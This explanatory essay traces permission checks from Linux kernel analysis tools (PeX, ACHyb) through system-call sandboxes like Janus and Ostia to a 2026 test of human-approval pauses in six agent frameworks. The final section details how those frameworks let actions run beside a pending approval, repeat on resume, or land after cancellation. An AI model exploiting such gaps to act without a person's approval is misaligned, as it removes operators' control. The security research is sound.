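When a program writes to a file, the kernel's general file-handling code calls whatever function is in the write_iter slot for that file. You can't tell from that line of code which file system the call will reach. The largest configuration of Linux 4.18.5 has about 115,000 calls like this. A tool that can't follow them misses every path that continues through them, and one that assumes too many possible targets reports paths that don't exist.

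The simplest approach is to match types. A call can only lead to a function that takes the same types of argument and returns the same type of result. But read_iter and write_iter have the same type, so this method concludes that a write might call ext4's read function. On the largest configuration it gave each indirect call an average of 81,000 possible targets, about a third of all the functions in the kernel. (It counted functions that no code ever stores in a pointer, so a more careful version would presumably have done better.)

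More precise methods track every value through the program, which takes too much memory. SVF, a leading tool of this kind, crashed on a machine with 256 GB. K-Miner avoids this by running SVF on the code for one system call at a time, but it resolved only 1% of the indirect calls because the code that sets a pointer is often outside the part being analyzed.

PeX's own method, KIRIN, relies on the fact that about 95% of the kernel's indirect calls go through records like file_operations. The compiler's internal version of the code preserves each record's type and each slot's position, both where a programmer fills the slot and where the kernel calls it. KIRIN first scans the kernel and lists the functions stored in each slot. Then, at each indirect call, it looks up the record type and slot and treats the functions listed there as the possible targets. A call through write_iter can therefore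 lead to ext4_file_write_iter or nfs_file_write, but not to either of the read functions.

The common macro container_of broke this method because it finds the start of a record from the address of one of its fields, using arithmetic that discards the record's type. The researchers rewrote the macro to preserve the type.

| | KIRIN | Matching types | K-Miner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default configuration: calls resolved | 86% | 100% | 1% |
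| Default configuration: average targets | 3.6 | 10,000 | 3.6 |
| Default configuration: time | 1 minute | 1 minute | 9,869 minutes |
| Largest configuration: calls resolved | 92% | 100% | Ran out of memory |
| Largest configuration: average targets | 6.2 | 81,000 | |
| Largest configuration: time | 6.6 minutes | 1 minute | |

KIRIN still left about 9,000 calls unresolved on the largest configuration, and PeX can't see a missing check beyond any of them.

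The researchers also ran the rest of PeX with each method. On the default configuration, KIRIN and type matching each led to 21 of the 36 errors the team eventually reported, but type matching produced 1,885 groups of warnings against KIRIN's 1,135. K-Miner's method led to only six of the errors. The test counted only errors on PeX's own list, so it couldn't reveal an error that KIRIN alone had missed.

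### From 196 known checks to 2,088 groups of warnings

PeX starts from a list of known checks: three for file permissions, three for capabilities and 190 LSM hooks. The kernel has more, because developers often write functions that run a check on behalf of their callers. PeX calls these functions wrappers. If it didn't recognise them, it would report protected paths as unchecked.

PeX finds wrappers by tracing the arguments passed between functions. For example, the known check ns_capable passes a capability down to security_capable, which does the actual test. PeX then works back up from security_capable to other functions that pass it a capability in the same way, and finds has_ns_capability.

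PeX next infers what each check protects. For each place where the kernel runs a check, PeX collects the later function calls that the kernel can reach only by passing that check. It treats the called functions as privileged, meaning that they need the same check wherever the kernel calls them. One protected call is enough for PeX to infer this, so if ten places call the same function and only one of them checks first, PeX can report the other nine. AutoISES would probably have had too little to compare. But PeX also picks up functions that just happen to run after a check, so it removes 1,827 library functions, such as the one that compares two pieces of text, much as the CQUAL team had excluded harmless functions.

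PeX then searches backwards from each remaining function along every path that starts at a system call. It reports a missing check if a path has no check, an inconsistent check if the path has a different one, and a redundant check if the same one runs more than once. The analysis took just over eight hours on the largest configuration.

| | File permissions | Capabilities | LSM hooks |
|---|---|---|---|
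| Known checks supplied | 3 | 3 | 190 |
| Wrappers found | 19 | 16 | 53 |
| Functions presumed privileged | 537 | 3,245 | 10,260 |
| Groups of warnings | 221 | 850 | 1,017 |
| Errors reported to developers | 3 | 13 | 20 |
| Errors confirmed | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Each group holds the warnings about one function. The researchers checked by hand whether each function gave access to something critical, such as a device or a file system. They didn't know most of this code well, so they reported only 36 errors and suspected they had passed over others. PeX doesn't test whether the kernel can ever take a suspicious path, and the team built no exploits to show that an error mattered.

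Kernel developers confirmed 14 of the 36 errors. Seven were LSM errors, of which five were missing hooks and two were redundant hooks. The other seven were three missing file-permission checks, three missing capability checks and one inconsistent capability check. The redundant hooks were in the networking code of ocfs2, a file system that several computers can share. They made the kernel run the same check twice, which wastes a little time but exposes nothing.

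The search of the whole kernel led to five agreed cases of a missing LSM hook. Two were in the code that handles extra file attributes in eCryptfs, an encrypting file system that sits on top of another one. Another two involved an alternative way to change a setting. For instance, a program could change its displayed name by writing to a file, which skipped the hook on the system call that does the same thing.

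One missing capability check was more serious than any of these. Programs need the administrator capability, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, to adjust the kernel's record of how much randomness it has collected. PeX found a path from the input-device code to the function that makes this adjustment that skipped this check. Cryptographic software depends on the kernel's random numbers. The report drew several developers, including Torvalds, into the discussion.

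### Two routes to a symbolic link

The fifth missing hook was in XFS, a file system. A symbolic link is a small file that holds the name of another file, and programs normally read that name through the system call readlinkat. The kernel runs a hook for reading links, then calls vfs_readlink to fetch the name. PeX found that ioctl, which can also send commands to file systems, could reach vfs_readlink too:

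```
readlinkat -> link-reading hook -> vfs_readlink

ioctl -> general ioctl hook -> XFS's own ioctl function
      -> xfs_readlink_by_handle -> vfs_readlink
```

The kernel calls XFS's ioctl function through a stored pointer, so a tool has to resolve an indirect call to find the second path.

That path had the hook for ioctl but not the one for reading links. SELinux keeps separate rules for the two, so a program with permission only for ioctl could read a link that the policy was meant to keep from it. In the CQUAL study's terms, the path had complete mediation but not complete authorization.

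XFS did require CAP_SYS_ADMIN for this command, which ordinary programs lack. The kernel's developers disagreed about whether that was enough.

### Whether an administrator needs a second check

Zhang (2018) raised the question on the kernel mailing lists on 26 September, in *Leaking Path in XFS's ioctl interface(missing LSM check)*. Dave Chinner, an XFS developer, replied that these commands were for trusted maintenance tools, which back up, repair and defragment a file system and need unrestricted access to it. He considered the commands internal interfaces that security modules had no reason to intercept.

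Stephen Smalley, one of the developers of SELinux, answered that any interface open to programs outside the kernel should have a hook. Security modules exist partly to confine trusted programs to what they need, and holding CAP_SYS_ADMIN doesn't entitle a program to override the policy. Alan Cox, another kernel developer, was blunter, calling the capability "meaningless" on a system with a strong security module. The capability is broad, and 451 of the 1,167 capability checks that the PeX team counted in the kernel tested for it.

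Chinner objected that the kernel had hundreds of administrative commands with no hook of their own, and that adding one to XFS would do nothing about the rest. The new hook might also break working systems, because a mistake in a security policy could make a program that moves data between disks and archives suddenly lose access to the file system, risking massive data loss.

James Morris, who co-wrote the original LSM design, pointed out that every ioctl already went through the general hook. Chinner explained that the hook was almost useless here because it checked the wrong object. A program sends the XFS command to one open file, usually the root directory of the file system, and names the real target inside the command. The hook checks that open file, but XFS then opens and reads the target. To check the target, a security module would have to decode XFS's commands.

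Cox still wanted the hooks, because a full set would let an administrator, for example, allow file-system maintenance only from a login at a trusted console. Theodore Ts'o, who works on ext4, asked anyone who wanted this to first write down a formal security model, list everything that would have to change, and show that somebody would use it. Chinner agreed, and wrote that the storage code relied on the "in root we trust" model throughout.

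Darrick Wong, an XFS developer, sketched about ten new hooks for jobs such as managing space, repairing a file system or identifying files without using their names. Morris thought two might be enough, one for reading and one for writing. Chinner doubted that such coarse hooks would help, because ordinary users might reasonably want to do some of these jobs, such as taking snapshots of their own home directories. The discussion ended on 2 October without an agreed patch.

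Zhang and colleagues sided with Smalley, and they were right in principle. A hook can only refuse what the kernel's own rules have already allowed, so a module that had to allow whatever CAP_SYS_ADMIN permits could not confine a compromised administrative program. But Chinner made a good practical point that a program with this capability could also rearrange the blocks on a disk beneath the file system, so one more hook in XFS would have closed only one route among many. The lseek hook was deleted on the same argument, but in the XFS case a strict policy can try to close the other routes too, and it can't close this one without a hook.

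The PeX paper lists the XFS report as confirmed, although the XFS developer who sent the most replies opposed the change and the developers did not agree on a fix. "Confirmed" can only mean that some developers accepted that the gap existed.

### The reports that developers declined

Developers took no action on the other 22 reports. They judged nine of these not exploitable. In other cases, they said the tool was wrong about the purpose of a check.

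PeX found, for example, that the hook security_kernel_read_file usually ran before the kernel read certain files, but not when it loaded an ordinary program. Developers replied that the hook was only for firmware and kernel modules. The researchers could find no documentation of this, and the hook's name suggests a much broader purpose. They also found a part of the kernel that used the hook for other files. They recommended renaming the hook and documenting its purpose, so that administrators wouldn't base a policy on a misunderstanding of what it did.

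Another pair of reports concerned a function that changes which executable file the kernel associates with a running program. Two routes to the function required different capabilities. Developers answered that each capability was right in its context, but PeX doesn't take context into account.

Eight of the 13 declined LSM reports were about network connections that the kernel opens for its own use. The paper doesn't give the developers' reasons for declining these, but the missing checks would be acceptable under Smalley's rule, which doesn't require hooks for purely internal operations.

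At least one refusal looks wrong in hindsight. PeX had reported that remap_file_pages lacked the mapping hook, but developers did not add it until 2024. In *mm*, the patch that added the hook, Shu Han explained that a program could use the gap to get memory that was both writable and executable, even where an SELinux policy forbade this. Such policies make it harder for an attacker to write new code into a program and run it. OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists the gap with a severity of 7.8 out of 10.

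Moore (2024) submitted the four-line repair for Linux 6.12 in the pull request *lsm/lsm-pr-20240920*. By October, the repair itself needed fixing. Shutemov (2024), in *mm*, explained that the new call ran while the kernel held a lock on the program's memory, whereas the other calls to this hook run before the kernel takes that lock. IMA, a part of the kernel that checks the integrity of files, took the same locks in the opposite order, so two tasks could each end up waiting for the other forever.

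### Better lists and fewer warnings

PeX relied on its users to supply a list of checks. *Automatic Permission Check Analysis for Linux Kernel* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2022), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, found that 14 of the 190 LSM entries in the list for the default configuration were not real checks, and that eight real checks were missing. It also found that between 84% and 90% of the wrappers PeX had identified in that configuration were not checks.

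The new version finds the checks itself. The kernel represents each permission as a named constant, beginning with MAY_ for file permissions and CAP_ for capabilities. The tool looks for functions that receive these constants or compare something with them. For LSM, it follows the central table where security modules register their functions. Almost all the wrappers it found in the default configuration were real, but 14% to 36% of those it found in the largest configuration were wrong.

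This raised the number of reported errors from 36 to 45 and confirmed errors from 14 to 17. The three newly confirmed errors were a missing capability check, a redundant one and one that tested the capability in the wrong scope. None was a missing LSM hook. The researchers still had to sort through 1,879 groups of warnings, only a tenth fewer than before.

Zhou and colleagues also described a gap in PeX's approach. PeX looks for privileged functions, but the kernel sometimes runs a check and then changes a field directly, without calling a function. PeX would miss another path that changed the same field without the check. AutoISES tracks fields, so it is better suited to such cases.

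In the meantime, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021) had built a tool called ACHyb to reduce the false positives. They began with 101 published vulnerabilities in the kernel's access control and separated missing checks from misused ones. When a check is misused, the kernel runs it but can continue even if the check fails. In their example, from code that merges duplicate data in files, the kernel checks whether the program has administrator privileges, but on one path it continues even if the program lacks them.

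ACHyb looks for misused checks by assuming that every check on a path has refused permission, then working out whether the kernel could still reach the privileged function. It also uses a stricter test of which functions are privileged. Hu's team sampled 400 functions that each tool had classed as privileged, and judged the classification correct for 83% of ACHyb's and 8% of PeX's. Most of PeX's false warnings come from these misclassified functions.

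The tool then inserts a test before each suspicious call and runs the kernel on large numbers of generated programs, keeping only the warnings that these programs trigger. On the same kernel, the results were:

| | PeX | ACHyb |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 2,088 | 76 |
| Counted as real by Hu and colleagues | 14 | 22 |
| Share of warnings that were real | 0.7% | 28.9% |

The 22 were 19 missing checks and three misused ones. This is a big improvement, but the comparison somewhat favors ACHyb. Hu and colleagues describe looking for new faults only among ACHyb's warnings, so PeX's count may be too low. They reported seven new faults to developers, who had confirmed two by publication, and the 22 include the five unconfirmed ones. In PeX's favor, they credit it with 14 missing checks, which seems to include the two redundant hooks in ocfs2.

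The label "confirmed" is no more reliable here than it was for XFS. One of the two new confirmed faults was a missing capability check in _extract_crng, a function of the random number generator. Zhou's team reported the same missing check but listed it as ignored.

Because ACHyb runs the kernel, it also has the weakness of runtime analysis, which can miss faults in code that doesn't run. Its generated programs triggered only a little over 30% of the inserted tests, so it would have dropped any real fault among the rest.

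Neither tool can find an operation that the kernel never checks. Hu and colleagues thought such operations were rare because developers were unlikely to leave a privileged function with no check, especially in recent kernels. Linux 5.19, released the following year, added io_uring's command operation without a hook for it.

### Tools since 2025

A separate line of work looks for missing checks of every kind, including tests for whether an operation failed or whether a length is valid. *Detecting Missing-Check Bugs via Semantic- and Context-Aware Criticalness and Constraints Inferences* (Lu, Pakki and Wu, 2019), presented at the same conference as PeX, describes CRIX, a tool that compares similar stretches of code and reports the ones that lack a test the others have. The researchers examined its top 804 warnings, judged 278 to be new bugs and sent a patch for each. Maintainers accepted 151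 of the patches. That is a far better yield than PeX's, probably in part because developers can agree that a program shouldn't use an empty pointer without first deciding who should be trusted.

Newer tools also tend to look for kernel bugs in general, or for a type other than missing permission checks. KERAT (2026) looks for timing-dependent gaps between check and use. Several projects use language models, often for work that researchers used to do by hand. *KNighter* (2025) has a model write the static checkers, and *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (2025) uses models to find bugs on a large scale.

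*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part II* (2025) uses language models to reduce false alarms. It reports a false alarm rate of about 90% for tools that trace untrusted data through the kernel. In a typical false alarm, the tool flags a loop whose length depends on a number from a user's program, although code elsewhere has already limited that number. Recognising this takes some understanding of the other code, which a language model may be able to supply.

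*How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tests whether written procedures, known as skills, help coding agents locate real vulnerabilities in the kernel's source. It cites earlier research in which models' security judgements varied between runs or changed after superficial edits to the code.

These projects have broader or different targets, so their results give little idea of how many permission checks the kernel still lacks. A model could plausibly do much of the sorting of PeX's 2,088 groups, since most of that work is reading a function and deciding whether it touches anything sensitive. It would have more trouble with security_kernel_read_file, whose purpose nobody had written down. In the XFS case, the developers all understood the code but disagreed about whether a security policy should be able to restrain an administrator.

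## System-call wrappers, 1996–2007: checks placed outside the kernel

PeX had to search millions of lines of code because Linux's hooks are spread through the kernel. An older design, system-call interposition, checks each request in one place, the system-call interface, before the kernel acts on it. The code that does this is called a system-call wrapper, and it can be a separate program, a kernel add-on or a combination of the two. Of the designs in this history, it is the closest to an agent's tool wrapper, because both use a description of an action to determine whether other software may carry it out.

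### Janus and Systrace

Ian Goldberg, David Wagner and colleagues presented the first version of Janus, a wrapper for Unix programs, in 1996. MIT's *System call interposition* (2025), a set of lecture notes, describes the problem it addressed. Web browsers of the time opened some documents in a separate viewer, and a document could contain commands to read or change other files. Unix kept users out of each other's files, but the viewer ran with all of its user's rights.

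A program needs system calls to reach files, the network or other programs, so a wrapper at that interface can confine it without changing the program. Some earlier projects put the check in the standard library through which most programs make system calls. Jain and Sekar (2000) pointed out in *User Level Infrastructure for System Call Interposition* that a program can bypass the check by skipping the library and calling the kernel directly.

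By 2003 Janus consisted of a small kernel module and a monitor, an ordinary program that read the user's policy from a file. When a confined program tried to open a file, the module caught the request, paused the program and notified the monitor. The monitor fetched the details from the module and allowed or denied the request. The kernel then carried out the request as usual or returned an error.

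Janus checked requests to open files but not later reads and writes. A confined program started with no open files of its own, so it could use only files it had obtained through a check or inherited from another confined program. Skipping the checks on reads and writes saved a lot of time, but a later change of policy would not affect a file the program already had open.

Systrace had a very similar design and came with OpenBSD and NetBSD, two relatives of FreeBSD. Commercial antivirus products used interposition too.

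### Five pitfalls

In February 2003, Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* described what had gone wrong over several rewrites of Janus. The problems fell into five groups, the first being the wrapper's attempts to copy the kernel's state and behavior.

A policy might let a web server accept connections over TCP but not UDP, two standard ways of sending data. Janus recorded each socket's type when the program created it. But Unix lets a program make the number it uses for one socket refer to a different socket, and Janus did not track one of the system calls that does this. Its record could then list a socket as TCP when it was UDP. Experienced Unix programmers had written this code and several other people had read it, yet nobody noticed the mistake until a rewrite several years later. The fix was to get the socket's type from the kernel.

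Janus also reimplemented the kernel's file-name lookup. To apply a rule about /tmp/notes, it had to recognise that ../notes might refer to the same file, depending on the program's current directory, any links along the path and the program's root directory. Janus got some of these cases wrong. Garfinkel's team replaced the code with a call to the kernel's lookup function, which removed several hundred lines from the monitor's policy code.

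The second pitfall was overlooking an indirect route to a resource. A program that is not allowed to open any files can still create one by crashing, if the kernel writes a core file. Programs can also pass open files to each other, so a program may obtain a file without opening it. A program may also reach a resource through a service outside the sandbox that has more rights. Garfinkel soundly advised developers to identify every such route, but this advice did not explain how to find them all.

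The third problem was races. The monitor checked each request before the kernel carried it out, so something the check relied on could change in between. Many of these races involved threads, which are parts of one program that run at the same time and share its memory.

| What the request depends on | What can change after the check |
|---|---|
| A symbolic link | Another program points the link at a different file |
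| A path that starts from the current directory | Another program moves that directory |
| A file name stored in memory | Another thread, or a program sharing the memory, rewrites the name |
| The current directory | Another thread switches to a different one |
| The number of an open file or socket | Another thread assigns the number to something else |

Janus dealt with the third of these by copying the file name into kernel memory before the monitor read it, and making the kernel use the same copy. The code for this made up about a quarter of the kernel module. Copying the name did not address links, and Janus did not support multithreaded programs.

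The fourth pitfall was trying to make a complicated interface safe by forbidding part of it. Garfinkel gave three failed solutions to the problem of symbolic links, based on the team's own experience:

- Stop the program from creating links to files it may not use freely. Unsafe links may already exist, however, and other programs can create more.
- Stop it from creating or renaming any link. It can still rename a directory that contains one.
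- Refuse to open anything through a link, using an option that makes the kernel reject a name that turns out to be a link. That option covered only the last name in a path, and any directory before it could also be a link.

Garfinkel concluded that forbidding calls could not solve the problem in general. According to the MIT notes, Linux has since added a system call, openat2, that can reject links anywhere in a path. So a complete version of the third solution became possible only after the kernel changed.

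The last pitfall was that even a correct refusal can do harm. Some services start with an administrator's rights, do one task that needs them, and then ask the kernel to take those rights away. If the wrapper refuses that request and the service doesn't check the result, the service keeps running with full rights, which makes it more dangerous than it would have been with no wrapper. A casual look turned up several FreeBSD services that didn't check. Garfinkel recommended that wrappers either allow requests to give up rights or stop the program.

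On Solaris, another version of Unix, the tracing mechanism could report a refused system call only as an interrupted one, so some programs retried it indefinitely. Where possible, rather than refuse a call, Garfinkel preferred to give the program its own copy of a sensitive resource, which it could change without affecting anyone else.

Tools that only record system calls have most of the same problems as sandboxes, and can have more trouble because they can't refuse a call that would make later calls hard to interpret.

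### Arguments that changed after inspection

Garfinkel had described the races but had not measured how common they were in other wrappers. In August 2007, Watson, in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers*, examined three systems. (This is the Watson who later worked on TESLA.)

| System | What Watson examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generic Software Wrappers Toolkit (GSWTK) | 23 wrappers supplied with the toolkit | 16 had at least one fault |
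| Systrace | Two policies, one that logs commands run with another user's rights and one that confines programs (Sysjail) | Both failed |
| CerbNG, an add-on for FreeBSD | Rules supplied with the system | Faults in both access control and logging |

Watson confirmed the faults in some of the GSWTK wrappers by experiment and found the rest by reading the code. The 70% failure rate comes from samples supplied with one toolkit, so it isn't an estimate for wrappers in general, although the cause of the faults was common to the design.

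A program passes some arguments, such as the number of an open file, directly to the kernel, so the wrapper and the kernel use the same copy. But file names and network addresses stay in the program's memory, and the program passes only their location. The wrapper copied the contents to inspect them, the kernel later copied them again to use them, and they could change in between.

Several of the GSWTK wrappers without faults never read such arguments. One only counted system calls, and another refused all privileged operations based on the kernel's own record of who was running the program.

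Running entirely inside the kernel was not enough to protect GSWTK's wrappers. They were still separate from the code that carried out the request, and the wrappers and that code did not coordinate their access to the program's memory.

The same fault affected logs. A wrapper could record one command while the kernel ran another, leaving a false entry that looked normal. Some wrappers also replaced an argument with a safer one, such as a permitted network address, but the program could change it again before the kernel used it.

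Watson observed that wrappers seem to meet Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. They run where user programs can't tamper with them, every system call passes through them, and their code is compact. In the 2015 lecture *Concurrency and security*, Watson explained that this picture has "no time axis". It leaves out the possibility that the kernel does something other than what the wrapper approved, even though the wrapper always runs.

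Developers had tried several repairs. CerbNG made the relevant memory read-only during a system call, but this can disrupt a legitimate program that keeps other data in the same block of memory. Watson also found faults in the implementation. Systrace copied arguments to a reserved area, which other threads could still change. A research system called SLIC made the wrapper and the kernel share a protected copy of the arguments, but this was considerably slower. Even a perfect copy would only have kept the text of a file name from changing, and the name could still come to refer to a different file.

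Watson summarised the work in Light Blue Touchpaper's *USENIX WOOT07, Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007), reporting that vendors had at least six months' notice of the findings. Sysjail's developers withdrew it after the findings were published. Watson advised that "system call wrappers are a bad idea" unless one is willing to rewrite the operating system so that each request reaches the kernel as a complete message.

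### Ostia: the checker opens the file

Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum (2004) had already tried something similar in *Ostia*, where a trusted helper both approves a request and carries it out. They argued that the races came from having separate programs do these two jobs.

A kernel module blocks any system call that would give the confined program direct access to a sensitive resource. When the program tries to open a file, the module redirects the request to a library in the program's memory, which sends it to the helper as a message. The helper checks the policy, opens the file itself and passes the open file back. The program can then read and write the file directly.

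Like the early wrappers, Ostia uses a library, but its security doesn't depend on the library. If a program bypasses or corrupts the library, the kernel module still blocks the direct call.

The helper works from its own copy of the file name and its own current directory, which the program can't change. They still share the file system, so the helper must be careful when it follows links. It can be, because it chooses how to open the file, for example by following the path one step at a time. Janus, by contrast, could only approve or refuse the call the program had made.

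Garfinkel and colleagues compared Ostia with Janus version 2:

| | Janus 2 | Ostia |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of C in the kernel module | 1,400 | 200 |
| Lines in the monitor or helper | 3,000 | 3,200 |
| Time to open a file (3.9 microseconds with no sandbox) | 20.4 microseconds | 31.2 microseconds |
| Extra time to serve web pages | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Extra time to unpack and build a small program | 8% | 25% |

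Ostia's kernel module took a few days to write, while the Janus module took many weeks. Ostia's module was smaller, which matters because a bug in the kernel can expose the whole machine, while a bug in the helper usually defeats only the sandbox. Ostia could also run multithreaded programs. It was slower at opening files, but most programs spend little time doing that.

Some requests did not fit Ostia's design. A helper can't replace the program running in another process, so Ostia needed a special system call for starting programs. The kernel module also blocked a fixed list of calls, and somebody would have to update that list whenever the kernel gained a new way to reach a resource.

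### Why the checks moved inside

The LSM developers had rejected interposition before Watson's study. It would have let a kernel module intercept system calls without changing the rest of the kernel, but Wright and colleagues objected that it was open to races, might require duplicate code and might not provide enough context for a decision.

*Linux Security Module Framework*, another 2002 paper, by Wright, Cowan and colleagues, explained the point about context. When a request enters the kernel, it contains a file name that the kernel has not yet matched to a file. By the time the request reaches the disk, the kernel has discarded the name. The developers wanted their hooks at a point between the two, where the kernel has both the file and the details of the request.

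They still expected some checks to be made at the outer boundary. Their hooks covered routing tables only in part, so they suggested checks at a higher level, such as the system call, but warned that these might leave a gap between check and use.

Seven years later, LSM co-author James Morris was still arguing against system-call interception. Responding to a proposal on the Linux kernel mailing list, Morris (2009) called it "an inherently racy and limited mechanism" and referred its supporters to the papers by Garfinkel and Watson.

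FreeBSD's access-control framework prevents some races by making its checks inside the kernel. Before a program writes to a file, the kernel locks its record of that file and holds the lock through both the check and the write. In a 2013 article for ACM Queue, Watson explained that the framework deliberately does not give the policy access to the data being written. That data is in the program's memory and could change after the check, so any rule based on it would be unreliable.

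### What the single boundary offered

Once the checks moved into the kernel, they no longer sat at a boundary that reviewers could identify. A reviewer of Janus could go through the list of system calls and check how the wrapper handled each one. FreeBSD's framework has about 250 entry points, and the kernel code that calls them is spread through several million lines. Reading all 8,500 lines of the framework itself would not reveal a missing call elsewhere in the kernel.

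Watson wrote in the ACM Queue article that having fewer places that call the framework makes them easier to validate, but having too few gives inadequate protection. More specific checks also let a policy make finer distinctions, but they make the policy more complicated. FreeBSD first released the framework as an experimental feature in 2003 and added it to the standard kernel in 2009, a step that depended partly on growing confidence that the checks covered what they should.

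Garfinkel and colleagues had given similar reasons for keeping most of a sandbox out of the kernel. The kernel's internal interfaces are large, irregular and constantly changing, which makes code that depends on them hard to audit. The hook that disappeared from readv in 2002 and the late additions to io_uring illustrate their concern.

But the outer boundary always had gaps. In 2003, programs could already bypass it through core files and services that acted on their behalf, and io_uring later added another bypass. A wrapper also had to predict how the kernel would handle a request, and a wrong prediction could defeat a rule even on a path the wrapper checked.

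For a general-purpose kernel, the LSM developers were probably right to put hooks inside the kernel instead of wrapping system calls. A missing hook usually exposes one path, and a short patch can add the hook. The races in wrappers affected almost any rule that depended on a file name or an address, and a decade of patches had not removed them. Ostia kept a single boundary and avoided most of the races, but only by opening files and connections on behalf of the programs it confined.

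## Agent frameworks, 2026: approvals that do not hold every action

Ostia avoided most races because the program that approved a request also carried it out. Agent frameworks, the software libraries that run the loop between a model and its tools, usually separate approval from execution again. Many let a developer require a person's approval before a tool acts. The framework must then hold that action until the person answers, while other parts of the agent may still be running.

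In July 2026 Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher in London, published *Stop Means Stop*, a test of six open-source agent frameworks. Khan found that actions could take place while a person was still deciding. These are scheduling faults, unlike the authorization faults in some agent products, where a wrapper allows a call it should refuse.

### What an operator expects from a pause

Khan held the frameworks to four rules that an operator would probably take for granted:

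- No action that needs approval runs while the agent waits for a decision.
- A rejected action never runs.
- Each action runs at most once, even if the framework repeats part of the agent's work.
- No action takes effect after someone cancels the run or its time limit passes.

Khan argues that the frameworks' documentation implies these rules. OpenAI, for example, tells developers that when a tool needs approval, "the run pauses until you approve or reject it". LangChain, which develops LangGraph, says that an approval request suspends execution of the graph, the network of steps that makes up the agent. At least one user took this literally. Believing that LangGraph's interrupt function stopped the whole agent, the user asked in a forum post, *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow*, how to pause only part of it.

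Some designers don't want an approval to stop all of an agent's work. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system in which the agent can work on other tasks while an approval is pending, so one risky action doesn't hold up the whole session. OpenAI tells developers they can decide some approvals and leave others pending, and the decided calls can then continue. Khan accepts that harmless work may continue during a pause. The rules cover only actions with consequences, such as a refund.

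### Tests without a model

Khan replaced the language model with short scripts that always requested the same actions, because a clean result with a real model might only mean that the model never requested the combination that causes the fault. Each action wrote a log entry, so Khan could compare the time of the action with the time of the pause, decision or cancellation. Every result was the same in at least three separate environments.

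The frameworks schedule work differently. LangGraph runs it in rounds, LlamaIndex Workflows responds to events, Microsoft Agent Framework passes messages between components, and the OpenAI Agents SDK runs the tool calls that a model requests in one turn. LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph. CrewAI asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so Khan left it out of the approval results.

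| Framework | Parallel action ran during an approval | Action ran again after the agent resumed | Action landed after cancellation | Action landed after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
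| CrewAI | No approval before execution | No result | Yes | Yes, but the caller heard of the timeout only afterwards |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The action beside the approval

In the basic test, an agent had two parallel branches, one that asked for approval and one that performed an action. All five frameworks with an approval step before execution paused the first branch and let the second one finish. If the person then rejected the request, the action had already happened.

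A faster reviewer would not have helped, because in every failing test the action finished before the framework returned control to the program that could deliver the reviewer's decision. Khan also varied the length of the pause in LangGraph from zero to two seconds, and the action still ran in all 20 runs at each setting.

To find the limits of the fault, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph agents, each with one approval step. LangGraph starts everything ready in a round at the same time and does not begin the next round while an approval is pending.

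| Position of the action | Ran during the approval |
|---|---|
| Parallel to the approval step, in the same round | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel to the approval step, in a later round | 0 of 331 |
| After the approval step, on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

So LangGraph did hold whatever came after the approval step. The actions that escaped were beside it.

This makes Khan's main illustration a little misleading. Khan describes an operator who requires approval before a refund, but the refund goes out anyway. If the developer puts the approval step directly before the refund, LangGraph holds the refund. The refund goes out without approval if the developer puts the approval on a different branch and expects the whole agent to wait. Under OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide, developers mark each tool that needs approval, which makes the mistake less likely, but an unmarked tool can still act while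 a marked one waits.

Whether the second branch is a gap therefore depends on what the operator meant the approval to cover. As with the lseek hook in Linux, somebody has to decide which operations need a check. The second branch is an unchecked path if the operator meant "do nothing irreversible until I answer", but the framework worked correctly if the operator meant to approve only one call.

Khan also argues that the fault is hard to avoid when several branches can act at once and an approval pauses only its own branch. The framework can make every consequential action in the round wait for the approval, which loses some of the speed of running them in parallel. Or it can put the decision in a separate component that each action must consult before it takes effect. If it does neither, some action can take effect before the person answers.

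Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, an older kind of workflow engine that records each completed step so that a program can recover from a crash. A parallel action ran while the approval was pending there too. Khan did not count this as a broken promise, because nothing in Temporal's documentation suggests that waiting on one branch pauses the others.

### Actions that ran twice or landed late

Of the four faults, only the parallel action amounts to an unchecked path. The late rejection is a consequence of it. The other three faults concern repetition or timing, and can affect an action that somebody properly approved.

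Replay can repeat actions that the agent has already taken. When a person answers an approval request in LangGraph or LangGraph.js, the framework restarts that step of the agent from its first line. If the step charged a customer and then asked for approval to send a receipt, answering the request charges the customer again. The LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI frameworks avoid this by keeping a record of completed work.

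LangChain documents the restart and advises developers to put such actions after the approval request or in a separate step, or to make them safe to repeat. A reply to a developer in the LangChain forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume* reads, "That's not an anti-pattern; it's the contract." Replay in LangGraph is therefore a known design choice, but it can cost money if a developer hasn't read the documentation.

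Cancelling a run doesn't always stop a tool that has already started. Python can interrupt a function written to pause and let other work run, and the three frameworks that Khan tested with such functions cancelled them cleanly. But Python can't safely stop a worker thread from outside, so when a tool was running on one, the framework reported that it had cancelled the run, and the tool then completed its action. LangGraph.js had this problem with every tool, because JavaScript has no way to interrupt this sort of work once it has started. Whether cancellation works may therefore depend on a detail of the tool's code that the operator never sees.

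Problems with timeouts had the same cause, but the results varied more. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no time limit for a whole run, so Khan imposed one from outside, and the action still took effect after it expired. OpenAI's SDK doesn't allow a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, which seems the most honest choice. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late work finished, so the caller waited past the deadline and the action happened anyway.

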